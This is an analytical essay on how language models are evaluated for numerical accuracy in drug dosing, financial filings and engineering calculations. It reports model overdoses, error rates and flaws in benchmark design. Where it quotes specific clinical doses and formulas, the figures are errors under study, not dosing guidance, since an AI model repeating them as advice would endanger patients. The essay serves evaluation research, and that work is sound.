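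The experiment does not establish why this happened, but the mix of questions explains part of it. Of the 230 questions, 188 have a definite answer, so a model that answers yes or no more often can get more of those right and more of the 42 ambiguous ones wrong, and still raise its overall accuracy. The sheet may contribute to this by giving the model a number to compare with the proposed dose. In the question about another 500 mg, the proposed dose is below the 1,000 mg on the sheet, but the sheet does not show that the user never gave the time of the first dose.

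A short checklist covering the strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, 24-hour total and any missing information reduced false approvals for all eight models and helped them all recognise more of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4-mini became so cautious that it approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy dropped to 30.9%, lower than that of a program that always answers yes. The checklist and the sheet together worked reasonably well for the two newest models. GPT-5.6-terra reached 62.2% accuracy with a false approval rate of 12.3%, and still recognised 76.2% of the ambiguous questions.

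Kousar and colleagues also tested ordinary software. Their program searched each question for drug names, amounts and times, then applied the short, fixed label rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got 13 of those right. It failed most often because it couldn't work out the timing from the way people wrote, so much of the difficulty in these questions lies in interpreting the wording.

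### Insulin and the question nobody asked

Parents of children with type 1 diabetes have to decide on insulin doses many times a week, often because a reading is too high. Fast-acting insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, so a second dose given too soon adds to the first. Doctors call this stacking, and it can push blood sugar dangerously low. A common way to work out the extra dose is

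correction dose = (current reading − target) / fall per unit − insulin still active

Suppose a child's reading is 310 mg/dL, the target is 110 and each unit of insulin lowers the reading by 50. If no insulin is still active from an earlier injection, the child needs 4 units. If 3 units are still active, the child needs only 1. A parent who gives 4 anyway leaves the child with 7 active units, enough in theory to lower the reading by 350. The mistake in that case is failing to ask about the earlier injection, since the division is correct.

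In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models account for insulin already given. They combined six high blood glucose readings with 20 descriptions of a child to make 120 baseline prompts. In each prompt, a caregiver asks what to do right away. They counted a reply as a potential safety failure if it recommended an immediate correction dose without an adequate warning about insulin that might still be active. A warning against giving more insulin later did not count.

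Of four Anthropic and OpenAI models tested through the programming interface, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 34.2%. On 50 of the prompts, chosen at random, the chat version of Claude failed 58% of the time and the chat version of ChatGPT failed 98% of the time. A chat product has its own built-in instructions and may run a different model, so results from one interface do not apply to the other.

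The researchers then added a sentence of background to each prompt. When they wrote that the child had recently had insulin or a meal, the four models recommended an immediate dose less often, and failures became very rare. The models seem able to take earlier insulin into account when told about it, but they don't reliably ask about it. A reply that ignores earlier insulin in effect sets the last term of the formula to zero. A test that always gave the child's recent history would have missed the problem almost completely.

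The prompts were synthetic, and the study didn't examine what parents would do with the advice. Many children have a care plan that sets a minimum gap between doses, which might stop a parent from acting on a bad reply. Another model, GPT-5.5, did most of the grading, though it agreed closely with a human reviewer on the replies both assessed. The replies were general advice on what to do, so the failure rates don't measure how well the models calculate a number of units.

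### Doses when the kidneys fail

Doctors reduce the dose of many drugs when a patient's kidneys fail, because the body clears the drug more slowly. A machine that filters the blood can also remove the drug, so the right dose depends on the machine's settings too. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) described three such patients to six chatbots between July and September 2025, mostly using the free versions. The patients were an adult, an 11-year-old and a toddler, and each needed an antibiotic. Six investigators entered the prompts separately, and the team compared the replies with doses it had agreed on beforehand, based on the research literature.

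On average, the recommended doses matched the team's agreed doses 63% of the time, with half credit for the right daily amount on a different schedule. OpenEvidence, a system designed for clinicians, scored 94%, and Google's Gemini scored 28%. Scores depended heavily on the reference used. Claude matched the team's doses 69% of the time but matched those in LexiComp, a reference many hospitals use, only 28% of the time. Experts disagree about dosing for these patients, so a low score does not always mean a dangerous dose. But some replies were clearly worrying. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system, and Microsoft's Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg a day for a patient who was producing no urine.

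One of Claude's replies about the toddler, who weighed 10 kg, contained one error that would lead to an underdose and another that would lead to an overdose. Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the team's range was 800 to 1,200 mg. It then converted its own dose to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who set a pump to the stated hourly rate would give the child between 3,120 and 4,080 mg a day, around three times the top of the team's range. Claude got several harder steps right in the same reply, including the rate at which the machine would clear fluid from a child of that size.

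The answers changed a good deal between attempts. Each investigator gave one chatbot the same prompts three times. In the most extreme case, the highest daily dose was 11 times the lowest, a variation of 1,000%. ChatGPT's average variation was 469%. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its replies that the team examined, while Copilot did so once, but Claude's doses were no closer to the agreed ones than Copilot's.

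*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it describes its chatbots' answers as highly reproducible. In October 2024, pharmacists in Leipzig asked four chatbots whether to adjust the doses of any discharge medicines for 100 real patients from a geriatric hospital. They asked in English and German and repeated everything eight days later, producing 1,600 answers. The overall scores barely changed between the two rounds.

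But the Leipzig score also covers completeness, references and wording, so two answers can recommend different doses and get the same total. For one group of patients, Gemini's marks for recommending the correct dose differed significantly between the rounds, though its total did not. Hambrick and colleagues compared the recommended doses directly. They also asked the chatbots for a complete regimen, which left more room for variation than the Leipzig team's question about whether an existing regimen needed changing.

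In the Leipzig study, three of the four chatbots gave worse and potentially more harmful answers for patients with worse kidney function. The correlations between kidney function and answer quality were weak to moderate. Only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, the conditions in which a wrong dose matters most. The average scores therefore mostly reflect patients with milder problems.

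### Two results from the summer of 2024

Two older studies, which both tested versions of GPT-4 in the summer of 2024, show how much results can depend on the choice of questions. ChatGPT recommended an unsafe dose in nine cases out of ten in one study, but in the other it answered every question correctly and did better than experienced nurses.

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine calculations to 101 nurses who worked with children and to three models. The nurses averaged 93.14%. ChatGPT and Claude got every calculation right, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 66.7%. Llama's wrong doses were all too low.

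One of the questions concerns a 10 kg child who should get 10 mg per kilogram of dipyrone, a painkiller, from a bottle containing 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per ml, so the answer is 0.4 ml. The question supplies the weight, the dose per kilogram and the concentration, plus the size of the bottle as a distraction. Answering it doesn't require deciding whether 10 mg per kilogram is right for this child or whether the child has already had a dose.

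In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025) described ten patients and asked three chatbots for the maximum safe dose of a local anaesthetic. ChatGPT gave unsafe doses for nine of the ten, exceeding the limit by an average of 198%. Copilot gave nine doses, six of them unsafe. Gemini mostly recommended asking a specialist and gave three doses, two of which were too high.

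One patient weighed 120 kg and was taking another medicine that slows the breakdown of the anaesthetic. Both ChatGPT and Copilot gave 240 mg of levobupivacaine, which is 2 mg for each kilogram of actual weight. The researchers' reference rules cap the weight at 70 kg, which gives 140 mg, then subtract 20% for the other medicine, which gives 112 mg. Rounding down to a whole millilitre leaves 110 mg. The chatbots' multiplication was correct, but they used a simpler rule than the researchers chose.

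Many anaesthetists use the simpler rule too. In *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)*, Stefani, Fubini and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten cases to 50 anaesthetists from the Geneva hospital where both studies took place. Half used their usual methods and half used an app that applies the full rules. The table shows the percentage of answers that exceeded the maximum dose under three versions of the rules.

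| Who gave the dose | Full rules | Ideal weight only | Actual weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Copilot, June 2024 | 67 | 56 | 33 |
| Anaesthetists, usual methods | 79.2 | 60.4 | 38.0 |
| Anaesthetists with the app | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

On this evidence, the chatbots went over the limit about as often as the doctors. The comparison is rough because each chatbot answered each case only once and the trial allowed the anaesthetists an extra millilitre. With the same allowance, Copilot would have five overdoses instead of six, and ChatGPT would still have nine. The app's good result is unsurprising because it applies the same rules that define a correct answer.

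Some of the chatbots' answers were far off under any of these rules. For a 60 kg pregnant woman receiving a mixture of two anaesthetics, ChatGPT and Copilot both gave a limit of 270 mg of lidocaine. The limit was 40 mg under the full rules, or 80 mg when calculated from actual weight alone, as in the later trial. A dose of 270 mg is 4.5 mg per kilogram, which looks like the full limit for lidocaine given on its own, with no reduction for the second drug.

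### Complete questions and realistic ones

Newer tests show a similar pattern. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on reviewing prescriptions for errors, and the leading models matched or beat 27 hospital pharmacists on some tasks. The questions came from training textbooks, and the researchers excluded any with missing information. The result is therefore good evidence that models can spot a dosing error when they have all the relevant information, but little evidence of how they would handle a prescription when the patient's weight is missing.

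In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 100 invented kidney patients to find drugs that a doctor should have prescribed. The study did not test doses. Every case had complete data, and for two types of drug the prompt stated the thresholds for prescribing. The models found 97% to 100% of those omissions. For a third type, the researchers included patients whose kidneys had almost stopped working, for whom the guidelines do not settle whether to start the drug. The researchers used their own rule, which they did not reveal to the models. Agreement with that rule ranged from 10% to 85%, and the models gave a reason whenever they left the drug out. Yeh and colleagues sensibly treat the disagreement as a difference in policy, not as an error rate.

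Doctors and AI systems can still get drug questions wrong when they have references available. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, primary care doctors and an AI system called AMIE answered 600 questions about medicines, with and without access to drug references. Both did best on the easier questions with the references available, where the doctors scored 67.4% and AMIE scored 73.8%.

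People also do worse when the setting is more realistic. In the simulated resuscitations of children in *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, 36.2% of the doses that staff gave by their usual methods were wrong by more than 10%. An app reduced this to 15.5%. Nurses averaged 93% on the questionnaire, but its tasks were different, so that score and these error rates don't measure the same skill. Still, the results suggest that a questionnaire is a poor guide to performance in an emergency, and the same caution applies to a model's perfect score on it.

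### Measures to ask for

Judging a model for dosing requires both its false approval rate and the number of prohibited doses used to measure it. If a model approves none of n prohibited doses, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 114 prohibited doses in DoseBench, that limit is 2.6%. To show that a model approves fewer than one prohibited dose in a thousand, a tester would have to present about 3,000 prohibited doses, in questions like those real users ask, and get no approvals.

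The false approval rate should also count single answers. Kousar and colleagues scored the most common of five answers, so a prohibited dose that a model approves in two of five attempts doesn't count as a false approval. A user who asks once would have a 40% chance of getting that approval. The tester should also report the share of permitted doses that the model approves, because a model that refuses every dose has a false approval rate of zero. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 51.4% of permitted doses.

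For tests that ask for an amount, the tester should report the size and direction of each error:

error = (model's dose − reference dose) / reference dose

The 240 mg of levobupivacaine is an error of +118%, and the 270 mg of lidocaine is +575%. For another patient in the same study, Copilot gave 33.75 mg of ropivacaine where the maximum was 123.75 mg. The study counted this dose, 73% below the maximum, as safe because it was not an overdose, but it might have left the patient in pain. Too low a dose of an antibiotic can let an infection continue, so the acceptable error below the reference depends on the drug. A study should list the largest errors individually, because an average can hide a single dose several times over the limit.

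A model's behaviour when data are missing needs its own measure. The tester can ask each question with and without one decisive fact, as Healey and colleagues did, and record whether the model asks for the fact, states an assumption or answers without doing either. For drug doses, the facts to remove are weight, kidney function, product strength and the time of the last dose. The complete versions show how often the model asks for information already in the question. How cautious the model should be is a separate decision, and making it sensibly requires the results from both versions.

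## Testing models on financial figures

The figure needed to answer a question about a listed company is usually in a public filing, whereas a question about a dose often lacks a fact that only the patient knows. But the filing also contains similar figures, so a model can easily extract the wrong one. An annual report, for example, may give revenue for three years, for each division and for each region.

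People use models for three different tasks with financial documents, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability at the others. Finding a figure means locating one cell in a table, such as operating profit for 2025. Deriving a figure, such as a ratio or growth rate, means picking several cells, choosing a formula and doing the arithmetic. Judging consistency means deciding whether a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement agree with one another. Testers need reference answers for the first two tasks. For consistency, they need statements with known errors and statements with none, just as a dosing test needs both prohibited and permitted doses.

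### Masked numbers in annual reports

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to restore a number blanked out of a sentence in a company's annual report. The sentences came from management's commentary in reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, filed in 2024. The test gave models the tables from that part of the report, the line introducing each table and the sentences on either side. In one example on the project page, the number missing from a sentence about total reserves is 55.5 million barrels of oil equivalent.

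This kind of test takes little work to make because the company has already supplied the answers, and a firm could do the same with its own private reports. It only works if the tables and text determine the missing number. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge whether each number was recoverable, and kept only those that all three accepted. Experts also labelled a sample, and agreed with 276 of 287 such verdicts. The researchers then tested the same three models, whose scores are probably a little high because any number that one of them couldn't trace had been removed.

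The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. A smaller set has 300 numbers from nine companies, all labelled by hand. To separate lookup from calculation, Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into four types:

- a lookup, where the answer is in a single cell
- a comparison of one metric across periods or categories, such as revenue growth
- a calculation from two metrics, such as a profit margin
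- a calculation from three or more metrics, or one that takes several steps

Experts assigned the types in the smaller set. In the main set, each model classified its own reasoning, and a vote among the models that answered correctly determined the type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 16 models.

| Set and question type | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
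|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled, lookup | 212 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 66.0 |
| Hand-labelled, comparison | 58 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 87.9 | 36.2 |
| Hand-labelled, two metrics | 22 | 95.5 | 81.8 | 72.7 | 31.8 |
| Hand-labelled, three or more | 8 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Main, lookup | 1,606 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Main, comparison | 635 | 94.0 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 40.9 |
| Main, two metrics | 135 | 96.3 | 94.1 | 77.8 | 53.3 |
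| Main, three or more | 10 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

(The Claude Sonnet 4 figures for the main set don't add up. They imply an overall score of about 92%, but the paper reports 95.6%. The 82.6% for comparisons is probably a misprint, since a figure near 96% would reconcile them.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the reasoning matters most for reliability. The hand-labelled set supports this, since all four models did worse as the calculations became harder, apart from one small reversal for Gemini. The main set mostly doesn't support it, since Gemini did slightly better on two-metric calculations than on lookups, and Llama, an open model from Meta, did much better. The hardest type has only 18 questions across both sets, too few to rank the models.

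Lookups may be harder than they seem because they often return an amount of money, which a model can state at the wrong scale, while many growth rates and ratios are plain percentages. Scale errors were common. If Zhang and colleagues corrected only those errors in Llama's answers, its accuracy on the main set would rise from 37.0% to 57.7%. About a third of its wrong answers therefore had the right digits but the wrong number of zeros.

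The error this test allows depends on how the company rounded its number. The scoring rule rounds the model's answer and the reference figure to the precision of the less precise one, then compares them. If the company reports $20.2 million, an answer of $20.3 million fails. If it reports $20 million, the rule as described rounds to the nearest ten million, so an answer of $24 million passes. Reusing the method for work that needs exact figures would require a tighter tolerance for round numbers.

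In one question, a plausible shortcut produced a wrong figure. A property fund bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The missing number was the price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, without first subtracting the venture's mortgage. A table in the report gave an 18.1% share of that debt as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage was about $39.8 million. Subtracting it from the purchase price leaves $22.3 million, and 90% of that is $20.1 million.

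The report gives $20.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it by using $39.7 million for the mortgage, slightly less than the division gives. A model that did the division exactly would have answered $20.1 million and failed, while a less precise answer of $20 million would have passed.

### A believable margin from the wrong column

Most of the wrong answers that got past Nandula's checker had the wrong scale, unit, period or column. A wrong period is especially hard to notice in a ratio. Suppose a company's third-quarter report contains this table, in millions of dollars:

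| | Three months to September 2026 | Three months to September 2025 | Nine months to September 2026 | Nine months to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 380 | 1,150 | 1,090 |
| Operating profit | 32 | 38 | 115 | 109 |

Suppose an analyst asks a model for the operating margin in the latest quarter. The correct answer is operating income of 32 divided by revenue of 400, or 8.0%. A model that reads the nine-month column instead will calculate 115 / 1,150, or 10.0%. The arithmetic is right, both inputs are in the filing, and 10% is an ordinary margin. The margin was also 10% in the same quarter a year earlier, so the analyst would conclude that it had not changed, when it had fallen by a fifth.

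Mixing up the quarterly and nine-month columns is no easier to spot, because the resulting profit margins can still look plausible. Dividing quarterly profit by nine-month revenue gives 2.8%, which is plausible for a supermarket, and dividing nine-month profit by quarterly revenue gives 28.8%, which is plausible for a software company.

A scale error can leave the margin unchanged. If the model reads both rows as thousands, it will report revenue of $400,000 instead of $400 million, but the margin will still be 8.0%, so a correct margin is no evidence that the amounts behind it are correct. If it misreads only one row, the margin will be 8,000% or 0.008%, and anyone would notice. A scale error in a smaller item is more dangerous because the wrong margin can look plausible. Suppose the analyst wants the margin before a $6 million restructuring charge, which the company reports in a separate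 note. The right answer is 38 / 400, or 9.5%, but if the model reads the charge as $6,000, it will report 8.0%.

A test should therefore include questions for which a neighbouring column gives a wrong but believable answer. It should also include follow-up questions, because users who ask about one quarter often continue with "and the year before?" *K-FinHallu* (2026), which introduces a test of Korean financial chatbots, points out that existing financial tests don't adequately cover the errors a model makes when it loses track of earlier turns in a conversation.

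### Wrong answers about long filings

Some organisations have a second model check the first one's answers. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler et al., 2025) tested how well models do this. Each item has a question, a passage from a financial document and an answer that human annotators have confirmed is either correct or hallucinated. The model has to decide whether the passage supports the answer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which builds on the test, reports that the original passages are about 500 tokens long and come from four types of US filing: annual reports, notices of major events, fund summaries and the documents companies send shareholders before a vote.

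Ji and colleagues then embedded the material in contexts of various lengths. Models became worse at detecting wrong answers as the context grew, probably because a longer context contains more figures that resemble the right one, and a wrong answer can match some of them. Training a small open model on similar examples improved its detection substantially.

The test also varies where the relevant information sits in the context. If a model fails on long extracts wherever the relevant table sits, the user can send shorter ones, but if it fails only when the table is in the middle, moving the table may be enough. A user can check for both problems by asking one question with a known answer, first with the table alone, then with 50 pages of the same filing added and the table placed at the start, in the middle and at the end.

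Some scores appear in Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, an article by a marketing manager at Beancount.io, an accounting-software business with an obvious interest in the subject. Thrift reports contexts of up to 30,000 tokens, a best F1 score of 0.882 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and scores close to random guessing for models with 7 billion. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

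Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the model flags. If both were 88.2%, the model would miss about one wrong answer in eight. F1 can make a bad detector look better than it is. If half the answers in a set are wrong, a program that flags every answer has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667.

*Beyond Binary Detection* notes that misrepresentation accounts for 81.3% of the errors in PHANTOM's own breakdown, and that its reviewers remarked on the limited coverage of other categories, such as swapped entities. A good PHANTOM score is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a figure taken from the wrong company.

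### Agents that find their own sources

In FAITH and PHANTOM, the model receives the relevant text, whereas a financial analyst has to find it. Newer tests use agents, which can search for filings, open them and run calculations before they answer.

Early results were poor. In FinanceBench's own 2023 tests, GPT-4 Turbo with a document search system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of questions, according to *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026). FinanceBench is a set of 10,231 questions about listed companies. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on the first version of a finance-agent test from the testing company Vals AI, according to The Decoder.

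Current models do better, even though the questions are harder. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 19 November 2026, with 69.47%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 67.85%. Inkling 2 Small came sixth with 67.54%, at a cost of $0.18 a question, compared with $4.83 for the leader. The gaps between these scores are so small that the ranking is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

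These scores come from version 2.1 of the test. The best score on the previous version was 65.40%. Most of the increase must come from the change in the test rather than from a month's progress in the models, because the same models scored higher on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58.59% to 67.85%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 53.48% to 65.43%.

An average score also hides large differences between tasks. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* reports the best result in each of nine categories on the previous version of the benchmark. The best result was 84.8% for analysing earnings and 81.8% for general quantitative questions, such as comparing how quickly two retailers sell their stock, but only 52.0% for comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% for building financial models. These scores include partial credit, so an answer gets nothing if it misses a fact that the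 graders consider essential, but it can lose marks elsewhere and still earn most of the credit. The best model got everything right on only about half of the questions.

Vals AI has a commercial interest because it licenses 450 of its questions to customers. But it bases the published scores on a separate private set, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Three language models grade the responses.

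One of its sample questions asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US health insurers must pay one if they spend less than a minimum share of their premiums on medical care, 80% or 85% depending on the type of plan. The answer can depend on which revenue figure is used. In 2020 Centene's medical costs were $86,264 million and its premium revenue was $100,055 million, a ratio of 86.2%. The same accounts show combined premium and service revenue of $103,800 million. Dividing by that gives 83.1%, which is just as believable but falls below the 85% minimum. The model whose answer Vals AI published used premium revenue and explained why the combined figure was wrong. A model that used the combined figure would have reported a shortfall that didn't exist, even though both of its figures were genuine and for the right year.

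In *BIGFINANCEBENCH*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where agents go wrong. Finance professionals wrote 928 research questions and broke each answer into steps that graders could mark separately. One question concerns the software company Dayforce. Its 2024 operating profit was $104.1 million under standard accounting rules and $410.5 million on management's adjusted measure. Someone who accepts management's other adjustments but counts software development spending as a cost gets $320.4 million. All three figures are grounded, so graders need a definition of "Dayforce's 2024 operating profit" before they can mark an answer.

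The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the marks for the steps, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right. Most of the difference between models was in how often they found all the right inputs and definitions. Once an agent had found them, its score for the calculation depended much more on the question than on the model. The researchers caution that this describes the results and doesn't prove a cause.

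These scores understate how agents would do on everyday questions. Most of the researchers work at Rogo, which builds a finance agent, and they accepted a question only if Rogo's agent and at least one other leading system had failed it. The agents also couldn't ask the user what a question meant, which a junior analyst would do.

### Statements with planted errors

Judging whether a set of accounts is consistent requires a different kind of test. Panda took the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement of 43 large US companies from their annual filings and planted a single error in each altered copy. The errors are of four kinds:

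- arithmetic errors, where items no longer add up to their total
- errors between statements, such as a net income that differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement
- errors between years, such as an opening balance that differs from the previous year's closing balance
- errors of magnitude, where one value changes by a set percentage, from under 1% to over 20%

The models received 105 sets of statements, 43 clean and 62 with an error. The prompt included a checklist of relationships to examine and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen runs were complete, each with a different model. The table gives their results as percentages.

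| Model | Errors found | Clean sets flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1 | 83.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 60.0 |
| Seven others | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. The seven in the last row, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set they were given. Flagging every set without reading it would give the same 59.0% score, because 62 of the 105 sets contain an error. On Panda's full collection, where almost every set has an error, it would give 97.8%.

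A checker like this is useless in practice because it flags nearly all accounts, whether or not they contain an error. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 sets of accounts and 10 contain an error. At GPT-4.1's rates, the model would flag all 10, along with about 943 of the 990 sound ones. Reviewers would have to examine about 953 sets to find the 10 errors, only 47 fewer than without the model, and they would probably start ignoring the warnings before they finished.

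Most of the false alarms came from missing line items, not bad arithmetic. Panda's statements leave out many of the lines in a real filing, but the totals still include those amounts. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Of the model's 41 false alarms, 39 were real but harmless differences of this kind.

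The checklist probably raised the false alarm rates, because it listed simplified relationships between items and subtotals, which led the models to treat every gap as a fault. Panda wrote another prompt that warns about missing lines but didn't compare the models on it, so these rates shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of the models. Anyone who uses a model this way should say in the prompt whether the statements are complete. They should also test each new version, since Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean sets and Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them.

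Sonnet 4's perfect score also has a weakness, because Panda created errors by changing a value by a percentage, which often left decimals that no real filing would contain. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million. If the rest of the statement uses whole millions, a model can pick out that number by its format without checking whether the figures add up. Some of Sonnet 4's explanations pointed to suspicious decimals, while others described a comparison between statements.

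Panda then rounded the altered values to match the rest of each statement, so that $534.66 million became $535 million. Sonnet 4 still raised no false alarms, but the share of errors it found fell from 100% to 79.0%. Qwen 3 235B's share fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. The rounded test is the better measure, because real accounting errors don't stand out by having extra decimal places. Rounding also limits which errors any checker can find. A 0.5% error in a $100 million item is $0.5 million, about the size of the differences that rounding produces in correct accounts.

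A simple program with 15 fixed accounting rules found 51.6% of the errors in the unrounded sets, also without a false alarm. Sonnet 4 did better even with rounded figures, but the test included only 43 clean sets, so Panda puts the upper limit on the model's false alarm rate at 8.2%. For the firm with 1,000 sets of accounts, the model would find about 8 of the 10 errors and raise between 0 and 81 false alarms. To narrow that range, the firm would have to run the model on several hundred of its own accounts that auditors have already cleared.

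## Testing models on engineering quantities

Many engineering questions have several right answers, whereas a question about a company's revenue usually has one, which the tester can look up. For example, a floor could be safe with either steel beams or deeper timber ones. A tester who accepts only one of these designs would wrongly fail the other.

Even for a single design, the answer depends on assumptions the engineer has to choose. The formula for beam deflection given earlier applies to a beam whose ends can rotate freely on their supports. If clamps stop both ends from rotating, the deflection is one-fifth as large. Real connections fall between these two cases, so one engineer might calculate 10 mm and another 2 mm for the same beam without either making an arithmetic error.

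A model can also get a correct number by a wrong method. Suppose it calculates the cross-sectional area of a pipe as π times the diameter. For a pipe 4 cm across it gets 12.57, which happens to be the correct area in square centimetres. For a pipe 6 cm across it gets 18.85, but the correct area is 28.27. A test that used only the first pipe would miss the error.

### Exam problems with the working marked

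Gull and colleagues generate many versions of each problem in their test, EngTrace, to guard against a model succeeding only because of the particular numbers it was given. Engineers wrote 150 templates covering chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate value. Eleven models answered 15 versions of each problem without tools.

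One template asks for the peak flow of rainwater off a piece of land during a storm:

Q = C × i × A / 360

where Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, C the share of the rain that runs off, i the rainfall in millimetres per hour and A the area in hectares. In some versions the land has two uses, so the model must first average the two values of C, weighted by area. Suppose 6 hectares have a C of 0.30, 4 hectares have a C of 0.80, and rain falls at 60 mm an hour. The weighted average is 0.50 and the flow is 0.83.

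A model that takes the simple average of 0.30 and 0.80 makes a conceptual error, getting 0.55 and then a flow of 0.92. Another model might get the correct value of 0.50 but do the last multiplication wrong and also answer 0.92. Only the intermediate value shows which mistake the model made, so Gull and colleagues check the intermediate values as well as the displayed arithmetic.

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages. The final-answer score includes half credit for partly correct answers.

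| Model | Final-answer score | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Correct answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7 | 69.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 51.3 | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 14.7 |

The second column of figures matters more than the first to someone who will use a model repeatedly for the same kind of calculation. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% overall but did not get every version right for 28% of the templates. If a model has a 96.9% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 62% chance of getting 15 in a row right. Across all the models, each additional intermediate value in a problem raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

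Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have almost the same final-answer score, but the arithmetic check flagged far more of Claude's correct answers (14.3%). The check flags small slips, such as writing 0.95300 where the correct value is 0.95263, so a flagged answer doesn't necessarily rest on bad engineering. Claude also showed more calculations for the check to examine.

A more serious problem is that the check can miss a misstated physical rule when the model still reaches the right number, because the arithmetic may be perfect. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in the working behind correct answers. Their automatic calculation checks caught none of them, and none of the four language models they tried as graders caught more than about a third. The figures in the last column are therefore weak evidence of how often models reach right answers using wrong physics.

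Three experts also read 137 wrong answers from four of the models. Calculation slips were the most common fault in all four, even though the experts looked for conceptual faults first (invented content, a wrong set-up or a wrong formula) and counted an answer with both kinds of fault as conceptual. The wording of the questions may explain why slips were so common. The rainwater question, for example, gives the method and the formula, so a model has little to get wrong except the averaging and the arithmetic. Conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

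### Heat shields and plausible errors

Choosing the method is a much larger part of the work in *TPS-CalcBench*, the test of heat-shield calculations. Its 420 problems come from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight, or flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. Heat-shield designers need to know how much heat will reach each part of the surface, and a formula that works at twice the speed of sound can fail at twenty times the speed of sound.

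The test sorts answers into four bands by the size of the error and gives partial credit for near misses. The table gives the percentage of problems in each band for four of the models.

| Error | Credit | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1.0 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 33.6 | 9.8 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.7 | 29.0 | 24.3 | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.3 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
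| 50% or more, or no answer | 0.0 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 52.1 |

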